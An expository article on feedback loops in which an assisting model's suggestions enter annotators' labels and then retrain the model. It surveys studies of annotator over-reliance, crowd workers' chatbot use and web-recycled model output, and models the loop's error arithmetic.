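# Feedback loops when an assisting model's judgments re-enter its own training labels

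## How a model's suggestions become its own training labels

Machine-learning systems mostly learn from labels, which are answers that people attach to examples, such as the species of a bird in a photograph, the outline of a car in a street scene, or a verdict on which of two chatbot replies is better. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so organisations that need many labels often show the person doing the work (the annotator) a model's answer and ask for corrections. If they then train a model on the corrected answers and use that model to suggest answers for the next batch, they create a feedback loop in which any mistake the annotators don't correct becomes training data.

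*From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes an annotation tool built around this cycle. In each round, an object detector and a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) draft boxes, names and descriptions for a batch of unlabelled pictures. A person corrects the draft. A separate model, the verifier, then checks the result for defects and sends doubtful items back for a second human review. The developers then update the drafting model, and the new version immediately drafts the next batch. They also replace the verifier with a new one.

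The assisting model produces the suggestion, rating or critique that the annotator sees. The trained model learns from the resulting labels, and may be the assisting model's next version, as in this tool, or a different model. If the assisting model suggests "crow" for a photograph of a raven and a hurried annotator approves, the trained model learns from a raven labeled as a crow. When it becomes the next assisting model, it is a little more likely to suggest "crow" for another raven.

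Besides a name or an outline, a label can be the result of a preference comparison, in which an annotator reads two outputs and marks the better one. Chatbot developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any output, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. A judge model is a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs in place of a person. An answer key (also called ground truth or gold labels) is the set of reference answers against which developers score a model. The answer key can affect a model that never trains on it, because developers use the scores to help decide which version to keep.

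Models also help people produce the training labels of judge models and the answer keys of tests. *RoboJudge* (2026) presents a judge model for generated videos of robots. Its training scores began as the average of scores from three commercial models, and annotators corrected this average where they found a mistake. The annotators also wrote short notes of evidence, which one of the three models, GPT-5.5, rewrote as reasoning for the judge to learn from. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a new attempt to correct the labels of ImageNet, a photograph collection long used to test image classifiers. During a second pass, annotators could consult a model's predictions. The reason was an earlier case study of difficult images, in which annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer, or worked it into their own, in about half of the cases where it disagreed with them.

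### Three kinds of label

An independent label is one a person gives without seeing any model's output on the question. An assisted label is one a person gives, edits or approves after seeing a model's suggestion. A model-only label is one a model produces without any person's involvement.

The difference matters most when the label and the model agree. If an annotator who saw no suggestion writes "crow" and the model also answers "crow", the match is some evidence that the model is right. If the annotator saw the model's suggestion of "crow" and clicked "approve", the match may show only that the annotator clicked. A match between a model and its own unreviewed output is no evidence that the model is right. If someone publishes 10,000 labels, all marked "human", and a model agrees with 95% of them, the agreement could come from an accurate model or from inattentive reviewers. Nobody who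 has only the published file can tell which, because they can't pick out the independent labels to check.

Annotators don't accept every suggestion, and good suggestions can help them, but bad ones can make their work worse. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on a fact-checking assistant for human raters, a Google DeepMind researcher described a pattern that average accuracy can hide, in which raters do better with the assistant overall but worse than they would alone on the items where it is wrong.

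### A documented loop: ImageInWords

For *ImageInWords*, Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024) set out to collect long, accurate descriptions of about 9,000 images. PaLI-3, a vision-language model, drafted a caption for each object and another for the whole picture, and annotators corrected and extended the drafts. At first, three annotators worked on each image in turn. After every batch of 1,000 images, the team retrained PaLI-3 on all the annotations so far and used it to draft the next captions. With as few as 3,000 samples, the model's captions grew from an average of 15 words to more than 150, showing that the annotators' work had influenced it.

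The model's text could also enter the labels easily, because the team encouraged annotators to concentrate on adding detail and to remove only obvious errors. A detail that was wrong but plausible therefore had a fair chance of staying. The one safeguard was that annotators after the first saw both the model's draft and the previous person's version without knowing which was which. Garg and colleagues thought this could reduce any preference for the model's text, but they warn in their discussion of limitations that even the best drafts may bias workers "towards certain objects or phrases".

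They measured agreement by the overlap in wording between one round of editing and the next, treated higher overlap as a sign of quality, and cut the number of rounds once it reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each editor was working on existing text, and two versions of one document will overlap heavily whether the document is right or wrong.

Garg and colleagues call the finished descriptions "human-authored" and list their source as "Human" in the released benchmark. By the definitions above, these are assisted labels. They are also good. Human raters compared them with two earlier datasets of human-written descriptions on five criteria, including completeness and freedom from invented detail, and preferred the ImageInWords text by a net margin that averaged 66 percentage points. However, different annotators wrote the earlier datasets under different guidelines, so the comparison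 does not show what the ImageInWords annotators would have written without a draft.

A larger example is Meta's *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a model that outlines every object in an image matching a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Its training data came from what the team calls a "feedback loop with SAM 3, human annotators, and AI annotators". At first an older model proposed outlines, people accepted or rejected them, and other people repaired the failures. The team trained SAM 3 on the result and then used it to propose new outlines. They also trained "AI verifiers" on the human verdicts, and these took over much of the accepting and rejecting. On outline quality, the AI verifiers matched the majority verdict of human annotators 77.7% of the time, against 75% for a single human. On whether every object had an outline, the figures were 81.1% and 81.8%.

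People did all the verifying in the first phase, which produced 4.3 million of the roughly 146 million image–phrase pairs in the main image dataset, or about 3%. The rest came from phases in which people and AI verifiers shared the work. Carion and colleagues accurately describe this dataset in their text as a mixture of AI and human annotation, and they keep a model-only dataset of 1.4 billion outlines separate from it. But they call the mixed data "human-annotated" in the caption of one chart, so a reader who relies on the chart alone will be misled about where the labels came from.

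*ShadowTransfer* (2026), a dataset of shadows in overhead images of cities, also had annotators correct a model's predictions, but it keeps better records: it provides a status for each segment that lets others trace how human annotation and model prediction were combined. (The benchmark itself merges all the segments, whatever their status.) Without such records, readers have to reconstruct the history from the paper, and they often get it wrong. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports a re-check, done with the use of a model's output, of 100 human judgments about how conference papers had obtained their annotations. Even after quality control, 26% of the judgments were wrong, and a substantial portion of the errors mistook human-written annotations for model-generated ones.

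### Crowd workers who use models unasked

The developers in these cases chose to show annotators a model's output, but suggestions also get into labels without anyone planning it. Many researchers and companies buy labels and short texts from crowd workers, who take small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. A worker paid by the task earns more per hour by finishing faster, and so has a reason to hand the task to a chatbot.

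Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how many crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to separate ChatGPT's summaries from those people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Of 46 new summaries by 44 workers, the classifier marked 21 as model-written at its ordinary threshold and 15 at a much stricter one. This gives an estimate of 33–46%, which is rough because the sample is small. Keystroke logs offered some support, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

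*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study on Prolific, estimated that about one third of 168 workers used a language model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the researchers directly asked some of them not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards helped little, because only 11 of the 31 who showed the clearest signs of using a model admitted it.

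More recent figures vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in mid-2025, looking mainly for people who copied the questions and pasted in long answers. They suspected that 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk had used a model. No Prolific respondent admitted to it. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect coordinated accounts, because about 41% of respondents there came from closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used a model. All of these experiments also involved writing, where a chatbot saves more effort than it does in ticking a box.

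There is less systematic evidence about the ratings and critiques that train chatbots, but the practice exists there too. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies. Two said people had lost the work for using AI, and another showed what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, a company that hired two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and it removes people when it confirms they have used them. Cox does not report how common this is or which models the contractors used. If a contractor asked ChatGPT to rate one of its own replies, the model's rating would enter the data as a human judgment.

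In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) asked researchers what they did with crowd workers' answers that seemed to be model-written. Of 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they took to be model-written. Over half of those 44 excluded the answers, about a quarter kept them with a warning label, and 13.6% kept them with no special treatment. An unknown number of model-written answers also entered the datasets unnoticed.

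### Model output that returns from the web

Developers also collect training data from public web pages, and some of it is the output of their own earlier models. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a photo-tagging model. Some users post pictures with the model's tags. They may not check the tags first, and no one else reviews them. If the model regularly tags female doctors as nurses, its developers may collect those tags the next time they gather data, mixed in with tags that people chose themselves.

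Google researchers found an early case of this problem in machine translation. Translation systems learn from pairs of documents with the same meaning in two languages, which are plentiful on the web. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, searched a collection of these pairs for pages whose code showed that a translation plug-in had produced the text. Such pages made up 50.6% of the Tagalog documents paired with English, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician. A system that trained on them would reinforce the errors of its earlier versions.

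Their remedy was to mark the system's translations so that Google could recognise them later and leave them out. A sentence usually has several acceptable translations. A secret function turns each candidate into a string of ones and zeros that behaves like a series of coin tosses, and the system favours candidates with more ones, at a small and adjustable cost in quality. Ordinary text should come out about half ones. To test a document, one applies the function to its text, counts x ones among n digits, and computes how often fair coin tosses would give at least that many:

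$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{i=x}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

If the probability falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05, the document counts as the system's own work. The test works much better on longer documents. Chance produces a share of at least 55% ones about 18% of the time in 100 digits, but less than once in 1,000 times in 1,000 digits. The researchers applied the function to overlapping runs of three to five words, so that changing one word alters only a few of the digits. Only someone who holds the secret function can run the test, and it detects only text that carries this particular mark, so it misses another company's translations.

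### When a biased label becomes a loop

Labels that lean toward a model's suggestions create a feedback loop only if they help train a model whose output annotators will see when they label again. If a museum uses a model to help catalogue its photographs and trains nothing on the catalogue, the errors stay in the catalogue and stop accumulating when the work ends. In the workflow that *RoboJudge* describes, three commercial models propose labels to annotators, whose labels then train a new judge. This would become a loop if developers used that judge to propose scores for the next set of videos.

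Once the loop has closed, each round carries human corrections into the model and uncorrected model errors into the labels. The captions in ImageInWords improved because the corrections reached the model. The same retraining would also have taught the model any errors the annotators had missed, and those errors would have reappeared in the suggestions shown to the next annotators. What determines whether, over many rounds, the process settles on the judgments people would have made independently or on the model's?

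## How far a suggestion moves the label

The outcome over many rounds depends first on how an annotator responds to a suggestion they would not have chosen themselves.

Two numbers describe what annotators do at this point. The pull (α) is the fraction of the distance from the independent judgment to the suggestion that the assisted label travels:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{assisted label} - \text{independent label}}{\text{suggestion} - \text{independent label}}$$

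Suppose an annotator would give a chatbot's reply 4 out of 10 without help, sees a suggested 8, and settles on 7. The label has moved three of the four points toward the suggestion, so the pull is 0.75. A pull of 0 means the suggestion had no effect, and a pull of 1 means the annotator copied it. If the annotator would have given an 8 anyway, the pull is zero divided by zero, so influence can be measured only on items where the annotator and the model would have disagreed.

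A categorical label, such as "raven" or "crow" for a photograph, can't move part of the way toward a suggestion, so a more useful number is the wrong-approval rate (p), the chance that one annotator approves a suggestion when they would have chosen a different label alone. The suggestion may still be the better answer, even though the approval is counted as wrong.

The overall acceptance rate is easier to record, but it can't stand in for p. Let d be the share of suggestions that independent labels would contradict, and let a be the rate at which annotators accept the rest. The overall acceptance rate A is then

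$$A = (1-d)\,a + d\,p$$

Two teams can each accept 90 out of 100 suggestions but send different numbers of errors back into training. If one team's model is right 90 times and the annotators reject all ten errors, then p, the share of wrong suggestions they accept, is 0. If the other team's model is right 80 times and the annotators accept those 80 along with ten of the 20 errors, p is 0.5 and ten errors go back into training.

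### Measuring the effect

To measure pull or wrong approvals, researchers need to know what annotators would have said alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers record a person's answer, reveal the model's, and then let the person answer again. They count how often people switch or, for numerical answers, calculate the "weight of advice", which is the same fraction as the pull. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) did this in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* with 69 people who made forecasts about city services. When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, they gave their own first forecast roughly one-third of the weight in their final one, so the two recommendations together had a pull of about two-thirds.

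Annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset of what people's remarks reveal about them, recorded their own judgment before seeing the model's output. This order preserves the independent label, but it may understate how far suggestions move labels in an ordinary workflow, because people may hold more firmly to an answer they have already given.

The alternative is to give the same items to separate groups, with and without suggestions, and compare the results. This shows only the average effect, but each annotator works as they would in practice. Both methods are harder to apply to captions and critiques, because there is no single way to measure how far one text is from another. For these, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much people edit, or how similar two texts are in meaning.

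### Themes in conversations about vaccination

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared separate groups in an experiment with 350 annotators. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and Covid-19 vaccination. Crowd workers marked which of 20 themes each quote expressed, such as stress during the pandemic or mistrust of vaccines. Five workers labelled each quote in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

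The control group saw only the quote. The other groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, in one of three forms: a plain list of suggested tags, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or highlights on the answer options.

Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, it chose 81–87% of them, depending on the form of the suggestions. The share that all five annotators chose was 8% in the control group and 38% in the group with highlights.

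The unassisted majority passed over 60% of GPT-4's themes. Even if the assisted annotators kept every theme in the other 40%, they must have added 41 to 47 percentage points from the themes that the unassisted majority passed over. So roughly 68–78% or more of the suggestions that the independent labels contradicted ended up in the final labels. This is a carry-through rate (q), not one annotator's wrong-approval rate, because it describes labels after a vote. The vote offered little protection because all five voters had seen the same suggestion. Part of the shift in labels is noise, however, because a second unassisted panel would also have chosen some themes that the first one passed over.

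In the control labels, "basing decisions on data" appeared as a motivation for getting vaccinated in only four quotes, making it clearly the rarest of three personal motivations. When annotators had GPT-4's plain list on the screen, they found this motivation in 19 quotes, which tied it for second. A health department that relied on the assisted labels would form a different picture of why people in these communities got vaccinated.

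GPT-4's measured performance also rose, although its answers had not changed. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few incorrect ones. GPT-4's mean F1 was .47 against the control labels and .79 against the labels that annotators made with its plain list. The mean F1 of a second model, Llama 3.1, rose from .44 to .79 when annotators saw its suggestions instead. GPT-4's score rose most on "health education and support", from .20 to .76. This was one of the themes on which it had agreed least with the unassisted annotators. Its score stayed at .81 on discussion of life after the pandemic, where they already agreed closely.

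Inattention does not explain these results well. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and 66–79 seconds with them, although the extra time may have gone to an added question about the quality of the suggestions. They failed comprehension checks at similar rates in all conditions. Those who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers.

Some of the added themes may have been improvements. People overlook things when they work through a long list of options, and in *WhoSaidIt* a model correctly identified the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian after annotators had missed it. Schroeder and colleagues showed that the labels came to resemble GPT-4's answers, but they had no expert answers to settle which of its additions were right.

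### Fact-checking with and without verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowd workers judge whether single sentences from the chatbot Gemini's replies were accurate. Specially trained raters supplied the correct answers. An assisting model searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

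The team ran ten experiments, each with different participants. One offered no assistance, and the other nine offered different forms of it. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time. The team planned to send only these sentences to people and accept the model's other judgments, so reviewers would never have seen the model's confident errors.

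Showing raters only the assisting model's search results and selected quotations worked best. When the model's verdict was right, these raters were correct 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, against 61.5%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were correct on only about 45% of the sentences the model got wrong (0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 ≈ 69.8). Unassisted raters were correct on 61.5% of those sentences, which suggests that a little over a quarter of the raters who would have contradicted a wrong verdict agreed with it after seeing it. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this harm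 because it was still slightly higher than the 67.3% that unassisted raters achieved.

Jain and colleagues found over-reliance, meaning lower rater accuracy on cases the model got wrong, when raters saw a verdict together with either reasoning or a confidence level. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on these cases, but not by a statistically significant amount. Search results without selected quotations and a pair of opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because raters ignored them. Over-reliance occurred even though the interface warned raters in several places that the assistance could mislead them. A bonus equal to an hour's pay for raters who were at least 80% accurate did not reduce it.

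Raters who saw the evidence alone may have escaped harm because that evidence was good. The researchers sorted sentences by whether the model's final verdict was right, and a model can reach a wrong verdict from sound quotations. The experiment did not test whether raters would have resisted false or misleading quotations.

In a later wave, many raters had more practice, and unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen to 74.1%. Showing raters only the evidence no longer helped. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence level scored 70.0%, significantly below those who worked unassisted. Without the confidence level, the difference was not significant. As the raters' own judgment improved, following the model was more likely to replace a correct label with a wrong one.

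### Annotators who caught the errors

Other experiments give a more favourable picture of human review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse-gas figure labelled as an AI's suggestion, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They measured "undercorrection", the share of wrong suggestions that an annotator accepts.

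Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections than the rest, but the researchers describe this as only a "weak tendency" to save effort. In a separate comparison, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong had no meaningful effect on how participants treated the next seven. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators did not help either. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Among participants surveyed a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

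Annotators caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors in the digits of a number and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying a rule from the instructions.

Beck and colleagues had no group without suggestions, so their undercorrection rate includes both wrong approvals and mistakes that people would have made alone. The 18% rate for digit errors is probably close to the true wrong-approval rate, because few people would misread a number in exactly the way the suggestion did. The 69% rate for rule errors is harder to interpret, because many participants may have misunderstood the rule and would have given the same wrong figure without a suggestion.

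In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to decide whether each German tweet about the pandemic supported government measures, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally or had nothing to do with them. Seven students worked without suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. For the remaining seven, the researchers retrained the model on each student's own answers during the second round.

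Students corrected many suggestions. In the group whose model stayed the same, they changed 99 labels from "comment" to "unrelated", 101 from "support" to "comment" or "unrelated", and 88 from "comment" to "support" or "refute". Some errors were easy for a person to see, such as the model treating a tweet about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit as a comment on government policy. Students in this group did not become more trusting with time. They accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second.

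We still can't calculate the wrong-approval rate from these counts, because the researchers did not count the wrong suggestions that students accepted. The model was right on 68% of the expert-labelled tweets held back for testing, which is close to the acceptance rate, but students could have accepted some wrong suggestions and rejected some right ones. On 60 tweets with expert answers, students who saw suggestions were correct 91% of the time in one group and 83% in the other, compared with 71% for students who saw none. However, 94–97% of the suggestions for these tweets were right, so the result shows that good suggestions help but provides little evidence about the effect of bad ones.

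The researchers also excluded one student who spent less than a second on each label and accepted almost everything. This exclusion makes sense in a study of people doing the task, but in a working pipeline such a person's approvals would enter the training data unless someone noticed. Among the remaining students, retraining the model on each student's own answers did not generally increase acceptance. The effect varied by student, and the one whose suggestions had changed least from the original model's accepted the most.

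A machine's draft can substantially influence the final labels even when annotators edit it often. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) describes annotators who started from a machine's draft and marked the kinds of situation that words in a sentence evoke. They kept and improved part of the draft in 65.45% of cases and started again in 17.5%. Yet the finished labels were about as similar to the machine's drafts as to labels people had made without drafts.

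### What separates the cases

Subjectivity explains some of the difference. An annotator can check a number against a table but has no such reference for deciding whether a quote about vaccination expresses "trust". Even so, Jain and colleagues found over-reliance in a task with correct answers, and the students who rejected so many suggestions were doing a fairly subjective task. The four experts who wrote the students' guidelines all agreed on only a little more than half of the tweets.

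The visibility of the error fits the evidence better. The same crowd workers caught most wrong digits but missed most rule violations. The small model in the tweet study made obvious mistakes, while GPT-4's themes were usually plausible enough that annotators had no clear reason to reject them. If this explanation is right, a better model could make fewer errors, but annotators could approve a larger share of them. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as a system's output becomes more convincing. None of these experiments tested this explanation by comparing a weak model with a much stronger one on the same items.

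The evidence on expertise is less clear. Beck, Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no measurable bias when experts reviewed suggestions. But the practised fact-checkers at Google DeepMind, who were experienced crowd workers rather than specialists, lost accuracy when they saw the model's full output. None of the experiments here gave the same suggestions to both experts and novices, so it would be unwise to assume that skilled reviewers are immune.

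The evidence that the form of display matters is firmer, because Jain and colleagues varied it while keeping the task the same. Showing the model's evidence without its conclusions caused no measurable harm on the sentences the model got wrong. In the vaccination study, highlights produced the most unanimous agreement with GPT-4, but even a plain list doubled the majority's overlap with it.

The effort of making a correction seems to matter less, at least in short tasks. Participants who had to type a replacement value made corrections only a little less often. Annotators given the plain list of themes still had to select each theme themselves, so accepting a suggestion took more effort than ignoring it, yet they accepted most of the suggestions. Beck and colleagues caution that ten tables may be too few to show the full effect of having to type corrections.

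Because visible errors are easier to catch, the wrong-approval rate can rise between rounds even if the annotators do not change. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half in digits and half in applying a rule, and annotators approve 18% of the digit errors and 69% of the rule errors, as in the emissions experiment. They approve about 44 of the 100. If retraining removes the errors they caught and preserves the ones they approved, nearly four-fifths of the remaining errors involve the rule. The same annotators would approve about 58% of the errors in the next round. A team that measured p only at the start would underestimate the share of the model's later errors that its annotators approve.

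## What happens over many rounds: the arithmetic of the loop

A wrongly approved suggestion can fade or grow over many rounds, depending on both the annotators and how the next model learns from it. Simple models of this cycle, with invented inputs, show which quantities determine the outcome.

### Numerical labels

Suppose annotators score chatbot replies from 0 to 100, and consider one kind of reply, such as a long answer to a simple question. An annotator working alone would give it h. The model suggests m, and the pull is α, so the assisted label is

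$$\text{label} = h + \alpha(m - h)$$

Let e be the model's error, m − h. The label is off by αe, and a new model that learned the labels perfectly would be off by αe too. But training can add an error of its own. If the model picks up the rule "longer is better" more easily than its exceptions, it will overrate these replies a little even when the labels are right. Call this fresh error b. The new model's error is then

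$$e' = \alpha e + b$$

The error stops changing once e′ equals e, which happens at

$$e^* = \frac{b}{1-\alpha}$$

With no pull, the model would be off by b. Feedback multiplies this by 1/(1 − α), because part of each round's fresh error survives into the rounds that follow. (A bound that Taori and Hashimoto proved for web data contains the same factor, with α as the share of new examples that the model labelled.)

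| Pull (α) | Final error if training adds 1 point per round | Rounds to halve an old error if training adds none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 |
| 1 | grows without limit | never |

A strong pull also makes the error take longer to reach its final level. The remaining gap is multiplied by α each round, so at a pull of 0.95 a model that starts with no error is off by 4.5 points after five rounds and 8 after ten. A team that checked after five rounds would see less than a quarter of the final 20-point error.

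If training adds nothing (b = 0), any pull below 1 lets the loop correct itself, because every label moves at least slightly back toward h. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves more general versions of this result. In one illustration, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on the quality of the items, and repeated retraining still settles on quality. With a pull of 0.9, an old error halves every six or seven rounds.

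The loop returns to the annotators' judgment, whether or not it is right. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a related loop in which a model generates its own training examples and a reviewer only accepts or rejects them. For linear regression with ever larger samples, they proved that retraining can bring the model to the reviewer's view, including any bias in it. A stricter reviewer changes how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up. Without a reviewer, retraining doesn't move the model on average, as with a pull of 1 and b = 0.

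If the pull is 1 and each round adds a fresh error of b, the formula predicts that the total error grows by b every round. That can't continue on a 100-point scale, and b would probably shrink as the model approached whatever answer its design favours. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of Bayesian learners, each learning only from the previous one's output, converges to the learners' prior, meaning the beliefs they held before seeing any data.

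A small change to the numerical model gives a similar result. Suppose training moves the model a twentieth of the way from the labels toward a favoured score 20 points above h, so that the fresh error is 1 point when the labels are right. The final error is then 1.9 points at a pull of 0.5, 4.2 at 0.8 and 10.3 at 0.95. At a pull of 1, the final score no longer reflects the annotators' judgment at all, and the error reaches the full 20 points.

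### Loosening the assumptions

The original formula assumes the same fresh error in every round. If the fresh error varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the model's error keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − α²). That is 1.2 points at a pull of 0.5, 1.7 at 0.8 and 3.2 at 0.95. Feedback therefore magnifies errors much more when they are in the same direction every round.

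Using a single pull for all items is another simplification. Hardt shows that when the pull differs between items, each item follows its own version of the formula, and an average can mislead. If the pull is 0.5 on half the items and 0.95 on the rest, the formula gives a final error of 3.6 points for the average pull of 0.725, but the true average error is 11 points.

The pull may also change between rounds. Beck and colleagues suggested that annotators who see consistently good suggestions may come to trust the model and accept more of its errors, although the students' acceptance rate in their study of tweets did not rise. If the pull approaches 1 fast enough, part of an old error never disappears. For example, if the pull is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, halving its distance from 1 each round, the remaining share of the error is the product of these numbers, which levels off at about 29%.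 Hardt proved the corresponding condition for mixtures of real and model-made text. Here, it means that if the pull α is never 0, the old error vanishes only if the sum of 1 − α over all rounds grows without limit.

Teams often train on every label they have collected, as the ImageInWords team did, not just the latest batch. The error then settles at the same level but takes much longer to get there, because the early labels keep the early errors in the data. Suppose the first batch carries the full error, later batches are the same size, the pull is 0.8 and training adds no new error. Halving the error then takes about 45 rounds instead of three. Independent labels make the error settle faster and at a lower level. If they make up a fifth of each batch and the team trains only on the latest batch, a pull of 0.95 on the other labels has the same effect as a pull of 0.76 on the whole batch.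 The final error falls from 20 points to about four.

The formula also holds h fixed, which would be wrong if annotators' own standards moved toward the model.

Hardt points out that three successive versions of a model are enough to estimate the pull if all these quantities hold steady. Suppose the versions score the same kind of reply at 80, 77 and 74.6. The second drop, 2.4, is 0.8 times the first, so the pull is 0.8. If the drops keep shrinking at this rate, they will total 15 points and the score will settle at 65. Annotators working alone might also give 65, with training adding no error, but the scores would be the same if annotators gave 60 and training added 1 point per round. The team needs independent labels to tell which is true.

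### Yes-or-no labels and the threshold at one half

For a label that is simply right or wrong, the loop depends on how often a wrong suggestion gets through. Suppose a model calls young ravens crows, five annotators see the suggestion, and the majority decides. If each annotator approves the wrong answer with probability p, independently of the others, the carry-through rate is the chance of three, four or five wrong votes:

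$$q = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

At p = 0.2, 6% of the wrong suggestions get through, and at p = 0.4, 32% do. At p = 0.5, the vote makes no difference. At p = 0.6, 68% get through, and at p = 0.8, 94% do. Voting therefore makes a mistake more likely to get through once more than half of the annotators would approve it. At the acceptance rates from the emissions experiment (18% for wrong digits, 69% for rule errors), a panel of five voting independently would pass 4% of the wrong digits and 82% of the rule errors.

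Votes are not independent if some suggestions persuade everyone more than others do. Suppose the average p is 0.4, but half the errors are obvious, with p = 0.1, and half are persuasive, with p = 0.7. A panel of five passes 1% of the obvious errors and 84% of the persuasive ones. Overall, it passes 42%, slightly more than the 40% a single annotator would pass. Very large panels do even worse, passing close to 50%, because they reject nearly all the obvious errors and approve nearly all the persuasive ones.

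*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general rule: adding voters can't eliminate the error exactly when some shared circumstance can push the whole panel below chance. Here that circumstance is a persuasive suggestion. The paper also gives an effective panel size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between their votes. In the example γ is 0.375, so the vote shares of five annotators vary as much as those of two independent ones.

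After the vote, the outcome depends on how the new model turns labels into answers. Many classifiers output the most common label among examples they represent similarly. If q is above one half, most young ravens in the training data are labeled "crow". The new model then calls all of them crows, annotators see the same suggestion again, and the mistake is permanent. If q is below one half, the new model calls them ravens and the mistake is gone after one round. Raising p from 0.49 to 0.51 can therefore take the model from misclassifying no young ravens to misclassifying all of them.

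Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved that such a jump occurs when a linear classifier learns from unlimited model-made labels. In their set-up, a reviewer keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, and discards the rest. The classifier switches from perfectly right to perfectly wrong when the share of wrong labels before review passes

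$$\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

At this point, the wrong labels that survive review begin to outnumber the right ones. Without review, the threshold is an error rate of one half. A reviewer who keeps 90% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to three-quarters. But discarding labels can't fix a mistake the model makes every time, because there are no correct labels to keep, so someone has to write in the correct label, "raven".

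The tendency to drop minority labels helps when errors are scattered at random. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) describes a model that learns from noisy labels, relabels its own training data and learns from the result. In an example with two well-separated classes, test accuracy rises from 89% to 97.67%. The wrong labels are a minority among similar examples, so the model tends to replace them with the majority label. It can't correct an error that affects most examples of a kind.

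Some models reproduce the mix of labels in their training data, as a language model roughly does when it samples its answers. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, two-thirds of them labelled "nurse". A model that samples keeps the share at two-thirds, while one that chooses the most likely label calls all the women nurses.

If the raven model uses sampling and initially calls every young raven a crow, the share it gets wrong falls to q after one round and q² after two. The mistake fades at any q below 1, but at q = 0.94 it takes about 11 rounds to halve. If training also reintroduces the mistake on 1% of the correctly labeled birds, the share settles at about 14% instead of falling to zero.

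### Performative prediction and stable points

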